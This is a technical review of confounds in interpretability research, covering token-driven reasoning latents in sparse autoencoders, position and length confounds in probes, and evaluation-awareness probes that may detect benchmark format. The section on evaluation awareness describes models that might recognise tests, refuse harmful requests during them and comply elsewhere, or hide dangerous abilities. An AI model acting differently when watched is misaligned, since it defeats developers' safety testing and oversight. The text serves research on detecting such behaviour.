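Researchers find many "reasoning" latents by contrastive selection, the same kind of comparison that produced the Qwen latents. They compare a corpus of chain-of-thought text, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, with a corpus of other text, and keep the latents whose activations differ most between the two. The difference may again come from vocabulary or style rather than reasoning, and contrast sets for deception carry the same risk.

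Chain-of-thought text has a recognisable style. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues used its vocabulary to select latents in a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing. AIRI, where several of them work, lists "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" among the words that such models often use. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein instead compared Pythia models solving maths problems with and without chain-of-thought prompting. With either method, a latent that responds only to the word "wait" could be mistaken for a reasoning latent.

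Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether contrastively selected latents respond to reasoning or to its usual wording. They call a latent a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- it fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text;
- it does not fire on other text that merely contains typical phrases, such as "therefore";
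- it stays about as active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

### Selecting the candidates

Their reasoning text came from two datasets. One has 1,000 hard maths problems with solutions written by Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, and the other has about 6,000 general questions with written reasoning. The other text came from the Pile. They sampled 1,000 passages from each source and cut them to 64 tokens, which prevents differences in length from affecting the result but leaves room for only a step or two of reasoning. For each latent, they took the highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's *d*:

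*d* = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the highest *d* as candidates. They did this for seven combinations of model and layer on both datasets, giving 14 main configurations. Three more models and two other ranking measures bring the total to 22.

The candidates separated the corpora only moderately, with an average *d* between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main configurations. When Ma and colleagues ranked one model's latents by AUROC instead, the top 100 averaged 0.667. Many candidates were therefore weak even on the first criterion.

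The choice of reasoning dataset also changed which latents were selected as candidates. In the six configurations of Gemma 3 that Ma and colleagues compared, only 11 to 32 of the 100 latents selected with maths problems were also selected with general questions. A latent for reasoning in general should rank highly on both datasets.

### Inserting the words

Token injection tests the second criterion. For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens, token pairs and token triples in the reasoning text where it was most active. They inserted a few of these into 500 passages from the Pile and compared the latent's activation with and without them. They tried eight strategies, such as putting three tokens at the start, spreading them through the passage, replacing random words with them, or inserting a triple.

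They then classified each latent by the strategy with the largest effect. If the difference was statistically significant, they called the latent "token-driven" for a *d* of at least 0.8, "partially token-driven" for 0.5 to 0.8 and "weakly token-driven" for 0.2 to 0.5. They called the remaining latents "context-dependent".

In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of candidates responded to injection, counting small effects. When these configurations are pooled, 44% of candidates showed a large effect, 12% a medium one, 18% a small one and 26% none large enough to count. Across all 22 configurations, between 43% and 96% responded. The effects were weakest in Gemma-2-2B, where at most two candidates in 100 showed a large one.

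These results show that a few tokens are sufficient to raise the activation of most candidates. They don't show that the same tokens explain why a latent fires in real reasoning, where it may respond to other things as well. Ma and colleagues also measured how much of each latent's activation in reasoning text fell on its 30 most activating tokens, which is more direct evidence about natural firing:

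| Model and layer | Respond to injection, maths (%) | Respond to injection, general (%) | Over half of activation on 30 tokens, maths (%) | Over half of activation on 30 tokens, general (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 17 | 79 | 83 | 41 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 45 | 56 | 30 | 73 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 27 | 75 | 64 | 41 | 78 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | 90 | 79 | 32 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | 90 | 78 | 47 | 69 |
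| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 89 | 72 | 48 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 77 | 59 | 52 | 69 |

The two measures often disagree. At layer 17 of Gemma-3-4B, 90% of the maths candidates responded to injection, but only 32% had most of their activation on 30 tokens. The candidates from general questions depended more on a few tokens than the maths candidates did in all seven rows, but responded less to injection in five of them. A more direct test of the explanation would be to remove the suspected words from reasoning text and measure how much activation remains.

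The size of the effect also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, injection raised the candidates' mean activation on maths from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text. But a few very active latents dominate these means. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning text, so injection closed only about a third of the gap between the medians.

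### A null for the strongest of eight effects

Keeping the largest of eight effects makes it easier for a latent to count as token-driven, but chance variation between passages explains little of the result. If injection had no effect, *d* would have a standard error of about 0.06 with 500 passages in each group, so fewer than 1% of latents would reach 0.2 with any of the eight strategies.

A more serious possibility is that inserting almost any tokens raises the activation of some latents, because it breaks up the text and changes what comes first. In the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compared strategies, inserting tokens at the start had the largest effect for 70% of latents. They describe no comparison with unrelated tokens. A matched control would insert equally common tokens on which the latent does not fire, use all eight strategies, and again keep the largest *d*. Without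 this control, we can't tell how much of the 45% to 90% is specific to the chosen words.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues examined the context-dependent candidates with a procedure they call LLM-guided falsification. Gemini 3 Pro saw a latent's top tokens and examples and proposed what it detects. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample, five of each per round:

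- text without reasoning that fits the proposed pattern, which counted if the latent reached half of its highest activation on the original reasoning text;
- paraphrases of reasoning on which the latent had fired strongly, which counted if activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum.

The search stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict on the latent. It classified none of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations as genuine, and classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. It also found no genuine ones among the 126 latents from the other configurations.

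Ma and colleagues print the results for 20 latents from Gemma-3-4B. Two of them detect the phrase "First, I need to". One of these was equally active on a plan for solving a problem and on a passage about wiping a table. It did not fire on a paraphrase that solved a sum about marbles without the phrase. This is good evidence against the label "reasoning". It also shows that a latent labelled "context-dependent" can still depend on wording, because the phrase is longer than any sequence the injection test inserted.

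Other counterexamples are less convincing. Two of the texts that supposedly contain no reasoning are about checking whether a car's tyres need air and escaping through a ventilation shaft before the guards return. Both contain planning, which many people would call reasoning. Some paraphrases also remove the reasoning they should preserve. One original passage contained a plan for discussing the ethics of AI, but its paraphrase only stated where the ethical risks are greatest.

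A search for counterexamples can also reject a fairly good label, since three failures are enough however many texts the label fits. But the searches ended too quickly for this to be the main explanation. Of the 153 latents for which Ma and colleagues give the number of rounds, 115 needed at most two. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, at least three successes in ten attempts would occur 7% of the time, and the search required three of each kind. The lack of a positive control, such as a latent with a well-established meaning that ought to pass, is a more important problem. Without one, the result of 0 out of 374 could partly reflect a test that no latent can pass.

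### Why a sparsity penalty might favour a cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such latents. They model an activation vector on reasoning text as

*h* = *a* *v*₁ + *b* *g*

Here *v*₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is the same in every text, and *a* is its strength. The vector *g* stands for everything that varies between texts with the same reasoning, such as phrasing and the order of steps. It is random, spreads evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, and has an average squared length of 1. The SAE's dictionary contains all *k* directions, at right angles to each other, as the columns of a matrix *W*. The latents' strengths *z* minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total strength:

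‖*h* − *Wz*‖² + *λ*(|*z*₁| + … + |*z*ₖ|)

The solution moves each component of *h* towards zero by *λ*/2, and removes it if it was smaller than that. The cue has a single component, which keeps a strength of *a* − *λ*/2 if *a* is large enough. The components of *g* have a typical size of *b*/√(*k* − 1), so they shrink as the number of directions grows, and more of them disappear. The theorem limits how much of their squared length survives on average:

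E[*z*₂² + … + *z*ₖ²] ≤ *b*² √(2/π) exp(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = *λ*√(*k* − 1) / (2*b*)

For example, if *a* = *b* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, the cue keeps 56% of its squared length for any *k*. The varying part keeps 42% if it spreads over 4 directions, 15% over 16 and about 1% over 64. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest components.

The model leaves out how an SAE learns its directions during training, and it treats everything except the cue as noise without recurring parts. Real reasoning has recurring parts, such as abandoning a plan. If a network represents that step with one consistent direction, the same mathematics predicts that the SAE will keep it. The theorem therefore explains a preference for stable, one-dimensional properties, which need not be words. Ma and colleagues present the theorem only as motivation for their experiments.

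### Steering is weak evidence either way

Ma and colleagues also strengthened each of the top three maths latents in Gemma-3-12B and tested the model on two sets of hard questions. Accuracy on a mathematics competition was 26.7% without steering, and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% when the three latents were steered in turn. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They call these changes "minimal" in their abstract, which does not fit a fall of 24 points. The science questions have four options each, so 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and the steering probably damaged the model's answers in general.

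An improvement in accuracy would not have shown that the label was correct either. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) reports that steering a latent selected by Galichin and colleagues' method raised accuracy on maths problems by 3.9 points from 86.5%. Steering a random fifth of the SAE's latents together raised it by 3.6 points. The two interventions are not equivalent, but the result shows that a gain of about this size does not require latents chosen for reasoning.

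The results of suppressing latents can be just as ambiguous. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) found that suppressing the most active latents in another DeepSeek-R1 model consistently disrupted its mathematical formatting and the boxes around its answers. The study concludes that reasoning and output structure are tightly coupled, but we would expect the same disruption if some of the latents represented formatting.

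### Detecting backtracking without "wait"

A better test varies the wording and the reasoning separately, as the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (abandoning one plan for another). Such a test could include a story, told without the word "wait", about a traveller who finds the road blocked and tries another route, and a request to wait by the entrance, which involves no backtracking.

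Wang and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs, which encode one token at a time, and SAEs that encode the average activation over 32 to 512 tokens. They chose a latent for each kind of reasoning and fixed its threshold before testing it on new passages and rewrites. With the verbal cues removed, the best averaging SAE's latent still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, compared with less than 5% for latents from two token-level SAEs. It also rarely activated on passages that kept the cues without the reasoning. Some latents can therefore come much closer than the results of Ma and colleagues suggest to meeting their second and third criteria. However, Wang and colleagues did not search for counterexamples to each latent, and a latent that recognises backtracking in a passage may not be involved in carrying it out.

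Lin and colleagues found differences among token-level latents too. They repeated the injection test on 100 latents from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and compared each latent's activation on paraphrases with its activation on the original words shuffled. The less a group of latents responded to injection, the more strongly its typical latent activated on the paraphrases relative to the shuffled words. They also measured how widely the influence on each latent was spread over the preceding tokens. In a random pair of one context-dependent and one token-driven latent, the context-dependent one had the wider spread 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer and SAE. The context-dependent latents may not represent reasoning as a whole, but they depend more on context than Gemini's uniform label of "confound" implies.

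The strict definition may also exclude latents that carry out part of a reasoning process. A model takes the words it has already written as input, so a latent for "wait" could help to start a revision even if it also fires on a request to wait at a door. Ma and colleagues accept that latents may mix a cue with an aspect of reasoning, and that reasoning may be distributed over many latents. Galichin and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but a natural defence of their method would be that a latent can respond to a word and still contribute to reasoning. If removing the latent after the model writes "wait" made revisions less common, that would justify a label such as "the word 'wait', which prompts the model to reconsider".

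*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) looks for latents that affect whether the model writes "wait" and then steers them to see how its reasoning changes. A latent that is active before the word appears can't be responding to that occurrence. But it may only make the word more likely, so the test still has to distinguish writing "wait" from reconsidering the answer.

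## Position and length mistaken for content

A latent can be mislabeled even if it responds to no particular word, because networks also represent where a token is in the text. Position is useful for prediction because, for example, a full stop becomes more likely as a sentence gets longer. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found neurons that fire only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever the text is about. It then searched for other position-dependent neurons by measuring how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron fires.

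### Latents that fire early, late or on the first token

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with texts of 64 tokens and examined the latents that fired most often. The top two were the same in every SAE. One fired on about 40% of tokens, increasingly towards the end of the text. The other fired on about 35% of tokens, more towards the beginning, though not on the first token. A third latent fired on about 30% of tokens but reached its highest value, usually between 14.6 and 14.8, only on the first token. Its weaker activations had no visible pattern. Someone who saw only its top activations might label it "capitalised words" or "headings", since texts often begin with these.

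Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which they call dense. To find out whether SAE training creates them, they removed the directions of the dense latents from Gemma-2-2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of equally many other latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the network. Sun and colleagues identified six classes:

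| Class | How they identified it |
|---|---|
| Position | The token's score along the latent's direction rises or falls with distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text (rank correlation beyond ±0.4) |
| Context-binding | The latent fires on long runs of tokens, and steering it moves the continuation towards the topic it marked in that text |
| Nullspace | More than a fifth of the latent's encoder vector lies in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the next token |
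| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same character |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing, with an AUROC of about 0.8 |
| Principal component | A pair of latents reconstructs most of the direction along which activations vary most |

These classes cover less than half of the dense latents. Latents for position within a sentence or paragraph are common only before layer 10, but latents for distance from the start of the text occur throughout the network.

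Context-binding latents are also easy to mislabel. One pair seemed to distinguish casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered such pairs and had a language model judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases for the most steerable pairs when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

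### How a concept inherits a position latent

Suppose a latent's activation rises steadily from the start of a text to the end, whatever the text says. Suppose also that a rare concept, such as summing up an argument, occurs only in the last quarter of texts and equally often throughout that quarter. On average, a token with the concept comes later than 87.5% of other tokens, so the latent detects the concept with an AUROC of about 0.875. Its top-activating examples come from the ends of texts, where the concept is most common, so they would seem to confirm the label "summing up an argument".

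When a concept occurs mainly in long texts, a latent that tracks length can be mistaken for one that detects the concept. If texts with the concept have 200 tokens and the others have 50, a latent that fires only after the hundredth token separates them perfectly. Averaging activations over each text doesn't solve this. A first-token activation of 14.7 adds 1.47 to the average over 10 tokens but only 0.25 to the average over 60, so the average still depends on length. Kantamneni and colleagues also explained their news-topic latent by text length.

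### Chain-of-thought states at the same position

Position was a plausible confound in research on which parts of a chain of thought help a model reach the answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve arithmetic problems step by step. They copied the activation vector of one token in the chain into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and checked whether the answer was correct. Copying from the first quarter of the chain succeeded 33.6% of the time for Llama and 36.0% for Qwen, compared with 22.0% and 23.2% for the last quarter. A probe could therefore predict success to some extent just by recognising early tokens.

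*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extended the experiment to 25 tasks with 9,120 questions and trained a linear probe for each task and model to predict which vectors would succeed. On questions outside their training data, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. Two controls, modelled on Hewitt and Liang's random tags, tested whether position could explain these scores.

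The first control gives all vectors at the same position the same random label. For instance, every vector at token 40 might count as a success and every vector at token 41 as a failure. A probe can predict these labels on new questions only by recognising the position. The control probes averaged 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, so the activations contain information about position. The real probes scored 0.221 and 0.197 higher, so they can't have only memorised a label for each position. But this control doesn't measure how much position helped them, because position completely determines the random labels but has only a modest effect on real success.

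The second control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so a probe can beat chance only by using each position's success rate. The control probes had an average AUROC of 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, so position contributed little. Selectivity, the real probe's AUROC minus the control's, averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. It was positive for all 50 probes, so position-specific success rates cannot explain the real probes' performance.

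One of the 50 results is weak. On questions about causal judgement, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of only 0.524, and its selectivity of 0.042 comes partly from the control scoring below chance, at 0.482. The other 49 probes all had a selectivity of at least 0.138.

Vectors at the same position still differ in other ways. In the arithmetic study, copying from verbs succeeded 42% of the time for Llama and 47% for Qwen, compared with 13% and 12% for the numbers used in calculations. A probe that detected verbs would score above the second control. A probe that detected easy questions would too, because the shuffle also separates the labels from their questions. Probes tested on other tasks still had average AUROCs of 0.663 and 0.630, with selectivities of 0.145 and 0.123, so at least part of what they learned was not specific to one task. These results support the label "vectors that produce the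 right answer when copied", which is narrower than "reasoning".

*Refit the Probe* (2026) controls for position by swapping whole sequences of labels between texts. This preserves the base rate at each position and the pattern of labels within a sequence, which shuffling each position separately would destroy. On three artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even, control probes did no better than guessing from position, while the real probes reached 94% to 100% accuracy.

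Other labels fail when probes are compared with a rule based only on position. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used probes to look for the step at which a chain of thought becomes unrecoverable, meaning that the model almost never reaches the correct answer from there. This step tends to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the chain in a 4-billion-parameter model and 75% in an 8-billion-parameter one. They therefore compared their probes with a rule that always picks the same relative position, such as three quarters of the way through. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the target.

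In the smaller model, a probe trained to find the failing step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. The averaged predictions of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings, so the activations may contain some further information about the failing step. Noisy labels may also have hurt the probes' performance, because each label came from only a few attempts to continue the chain.

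### The cost of matching length

When whole texts differ in length, the most direct control is to compare texts of the same length. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, did this for the distinction between reasoning and memorisation in Qwen3-0.6B. The first version of the dataset compared competition mathematics problems with short factual questions. Token count alone classified 96.5% of the prompts correctly (AUROC 0.994), so a direction that separated the two groups could have represented only length.

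Nabi next paired each mathematics problem with a factual question of nearly the same length. This removed the confound but left only 20 examples. Held-out scores from so few examples are unreliable. With ten examples in each class, a classifier that has learned nothing will get an AUROC above 0.72 about 5% of the time. With 200 in each class, that threshold falls to about 0.55. Twenty examples are also too few to constrain the probe, because a linear probe on 1,024-dimensional activations can nearly always fit any labels for them perfectly.

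To get a larger sample, Nabi added two more datasets and matched the groups within bins ten tokens wide, a form of the histogram matching that researchers also apply to evaluation-awareness probes. From 97,477 distinct prompts, this produced 200 of each kind. Looser matching left some of the confound in place, because the texts within a bin can still differ by up to nine tokens:

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
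|---|---|---|
| Length, original datasets | 0.965 | 0.994 |
| Length, after matching in bins | 0.648 | 0.665 |
| Weighted word counts, after matching | 0.960 | 0.991 |
| Best difference-of-means direction, after matching | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Narrower bins remove more of the length difference but leave fewer examples. They also change which texts the result applies to, since only mathematics problems and factual questions of similar length remain. No bin width would have removed the difference in vocabulary. The direction correctly classified only about 15 more of the 400 prompts than the word counts did. Nabi therefore describes it as separating the two groups of tasks, not as a direction for reasoning.

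Padding shorter prompts can equalize length without discarding examples. *Rift* (2026) compared honest prompts with longer ones that instructed a small model to play a role and lie about 20 geographical facts. It measured how widely each prompt's activations spread over different directions. Adding repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until the lengths matched raised their average spread from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lying prompts. The two groups remained perfectly separable, and *Rift* concludes that the gap is due to deception. But a repeated token adds much less variety than a role-play instruction. Padding with an equally long instruction to play an honest character would be a better control.

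### Length as a covariate

Regression keeps all the examples and estimates the effect of length together with the effect of the latent. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, used it to study why language models prefer one response to another. Their SAE had 32 latents and encoded differences between embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) of the two responses. A latent's value could be positive or negative, depending on which response showed more of the property. For each latent, they took the pairs on which it was active and fitted

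P(response 1 preferred) = σ(*α* + *βD* + *γx*)

Here *D* is 1 if the latent is positive and 0 if it is negative, and *x* is the difference in word count, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The coefficient *γ* captures the effect of length, and *β* captures the association between the latent and preference among pairs with the same length difference. To express this as a change in win rate, Wedgwood and colleagues averaged the following over the pairs:

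σ(*α* + *β* + *γx*) − σ(*α* + *γx*)

For example, if *α* = 0, *β* = 0.4 and the responses are equally long, a change from negative to positive raises the probability from 50% to about 60%.

The formula assumes that each additional word changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount, however much longer or shorter the response already is than its rival. If judges like slightly longer responses but dislike far longer ones, the best straight line might be almost flat, and a latent that is positive for slightly longer responses and negative for far longer ones would get credit for the effect of length. Adding a squared term or separate coefficients for ranges of length would help detect this. The formula also includes only one latent at a time, so it can't separate the effects of two latents that tend to occur together.

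Researchers can also remove length from the activations before training a probe. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt to predict whether the code a model was about to write would pass its tests. For each of the 2,560 activation dimensions, Di Cicco used only the training data to fit a straight line predicting its value from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. Removing length lowered the probe's AUROC over 444 tasks from 0.881 to 0.842, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

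Subtracting a linear fit to length can leave nonlinear effects of length in the activations. Di Cicco therefore also trained three nonlinear classifiers on length alone, and none scored above 0.657. This is stronger evidence than the subtraction because it suggests that length predicts too little to explain the probe's score. Task difficulty could still explain the score, since harder tasks presumably lead to more failures and may be recognisable from the prompt.

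Controlling for length can also remove part of the concept. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data on academic advice, many of the latents tracked wordiness and formality. A response that gives more detail usually needs more words, so comparing responses of equal length leaves out part of what "gives more detail" means. If the effect of such a latent disappears after the adjustment, the label may be wrong, or the concept may affect preference through length.

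## Evaluation-awareness probes that recognise the format of a test

Length is one part of a prompt's format, which also includes answer options, headings and fixed instructions. Format is a serious confound for research on evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that someone is testing it. Test questions usually have a distinctive format, so a probe that seems to detect this recognition may only be detecting multiple-choice options.

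Evaluation awareness matters because developers use safety tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. A model that recognised a test could refuse harmful requests during it and comply elsewhere, or hide a dangerous ability. Developers usually look for such recognition by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can mislead. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% against 11.0%). But when the institute asked the models about this after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations much more often (45.5% against 12.5%). However, the question itself suggests a test. Probes avoid both problems if they detect what their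 labels describe.

### How the probes contrast tests with ordinary use

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built an early probe of this kind for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote questions such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, and made two copies of each, one answered "(A) Yes" and the other "(B) No". They took the difference between the average activations at the two answers as the direction for each layer. They scored a new prompt by averaging the dot products of its tokens' activations with the direction.

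Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which labels each prompt as testing or deployment (ordinary use). The probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than just spurious correlations.

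These baselines did not use the words in the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on word counts from the same dataset, and it separated held-out testing prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment prompts are real user requests. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a testing prompt, while "write" and "message" indicated a deployment prompt. The classifier had the advantage of training on this dataset's labels, so its higher score than the probe's doesn't prove that the probe relies on words. But any direction related to the format or source of a prompt could score well on this dataset. Nguyen and colleagues had noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often contained more structured or formatted elements.

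### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a crossed design to separate the purpose of a prompt from its format:

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Casual format | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations | User requests as written |

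The user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The language model DeepSeek-V3 picked out the requests that could plausibly become benchmark questions and rewrote them, for example by adding four answer options.

The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the user requests 113. Devbunova therefore used histogram matching with 30 length bins, which left 1,076 prompts of closely matched length in each of these groups. Devbunova did not match the other two groups, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

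DeepSeek-V3 had also filled in answers to some of the questions it wrote. With those answers included, a probe trained in the usual way classified 55% to 70% of these multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the share rose to about 94%. Real benchmark questions come without answers, so the answers had made the rewrites look less like a test and hidden part of the effect of format.

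Devbunova trained two kinds of probe on the last token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B. The standard probe learned to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests, as in earlier work. The crossed probe trained on all four groups. At layer 24, they classified these shares of prompts as evaluation:

| Probe | Benchmark questions (%) | MuTual lines (%) | User requests (%) | Reformatted user requests (%) |
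|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Crossed | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The other layers gave similar results. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on the standard probe, so the probe was responding to the layout of a benchmark question and not to formal language. This is strong evidence against the label "evaluation awareness" for the standard probe, at least in this model.

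### Does the crossed probe detect evaluations?

Devbunova concludes that the crossed probe learned the underlying concept, but it could instead have learned to recognise the source of the text, which still predicts the label even though format no longer does. Every casual evaluation prompt comes from MuTual, every formatted evaluation prompt from one of three benchmarks, and every deployment prompt from ShareGPT. Devbunova split the pooled prompts at random, so the same sources appear in the training and test sets. The probe could have learned to recognise MuTual dialogues and to tell real benchmark questions from those written by DeepSeek-V3.

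The perfect score on MuTual makes this more likely. Devbunova kept only the first line of each dialogue, removing the question that made it a test. A model has little reason to infer an evaluation from a line of ordinary conversation, so a probe that identifies every such line has probably learned something about MuTual. For the same reason, the standard probe's 0% on these lines is weaker evidence against it than its 94.5% on reformatted requests.

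Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluation. This could mean that the crossed probe learned only its own sources, or that Llama does not represent those prompts as tests. A better check would leave out one source at a time, for example by training without MuTual and testing on it.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a latent in Gemma-3-1B whose average activation was 12.3 on Devbunova's benchmark questions, at most 1.7 on the rewritten requests and 0.04 on the MuTual lines. The tokens most associated with it include words for "statement" in several languages. A probe could use such a latent to tell the benchmark questions from the rewritten requests without detecting an evaluation.

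They also applied probes in the style of Nguyen and colleagues to the crossed data. These probes had not been trained on the four groups, so they could not have learned to recognise the groups' sources. In ten Gemma models, the probes scored between 0.63 and 0.75 at their best layers, but only 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over all layers. When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether the prompts were evaluations, the best AUROC in 32 runs was 0.622. Several models that had done well on chat transcripts judged these prompts by their format, scoring above 0.9 on benchmark questions and near zero on reformatted requests.

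In another test, a trained probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the Situational Awareness Dataset after rewrites that lowered Gemma-2-9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues interpret this as a representation of evaluation that persists when behaviour changes. But these rewrites add a fixed passage before or after each prompt and leave in place the words that distinguish the two classes, so a probe that detected those words would also keep a high AUROC.

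Format can also be a legitimate clue, since someone who sends a chatbot a question with four lettered options may well be testing it, whatever the purpose of the original request. A model could infer from the format that it is being tested, and a probe might detect that inference. The crossed design labels prompts by their origin, so when the inference is wrong, the design can't show whether the probe detected it or merely detected the lettered options.

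### Thirty-six wordings of the same contrast

Researchers have also used these probes to compare models of different sizes. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that evaluation awareness increases with size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that as size increased, scores fell from 0.756 to 0.586 in Gemma 2 and went up and down in Qwen2.5.

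Noël showed that either trend can result from how the researcher words the contrast. Noël wrote six introductions that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and placed them around identical task text. Pairing each evaluation introduction with each ordinary-use introduction gave 36 pairs, called wrappers. For each wrapper, Noël calculated a difference of means in four Qwen2.5 models and tested it on the Situational Awareness Dataset. The score was the best layer's distance from an AUROC of 0.5.

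Across the 36 wrappers, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15. Changing only the deployment introduction was enough to reverse it. In these examples, the evaluation introduction always describes a trial that supervisors are monitoring:

| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
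|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A range this wide is unsurprising with only four models, because every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely if the scores were random draws from a bell curve. Noël therefore split the test prompts in half and calculated each wrapper's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, so the slopes depend much more on the wrapper than on which test prompts Noël used. There were also both positive and negative correlations in six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models, although most were positive.

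Noël then divided the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores among the models, the wrappers, the test prompts and their interactions. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of it. The interaction between model and wrapper was much larger, which means that different wrappers rank the models differently. The reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *W*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *R*/(*kn*))

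Here *M* is the variance between models, *W* is the variance from models responding differently to wrappers, *I* is the variance from models responding differently to test prompts, and *R* is the remainder. The comparison uses *k* wrappers and *n* blocks of test prompts. With one wrapper, reliability was 0.018, and unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a reliability of 0.8 would require about nine wrappers, if models differ as much as published scores suggest.

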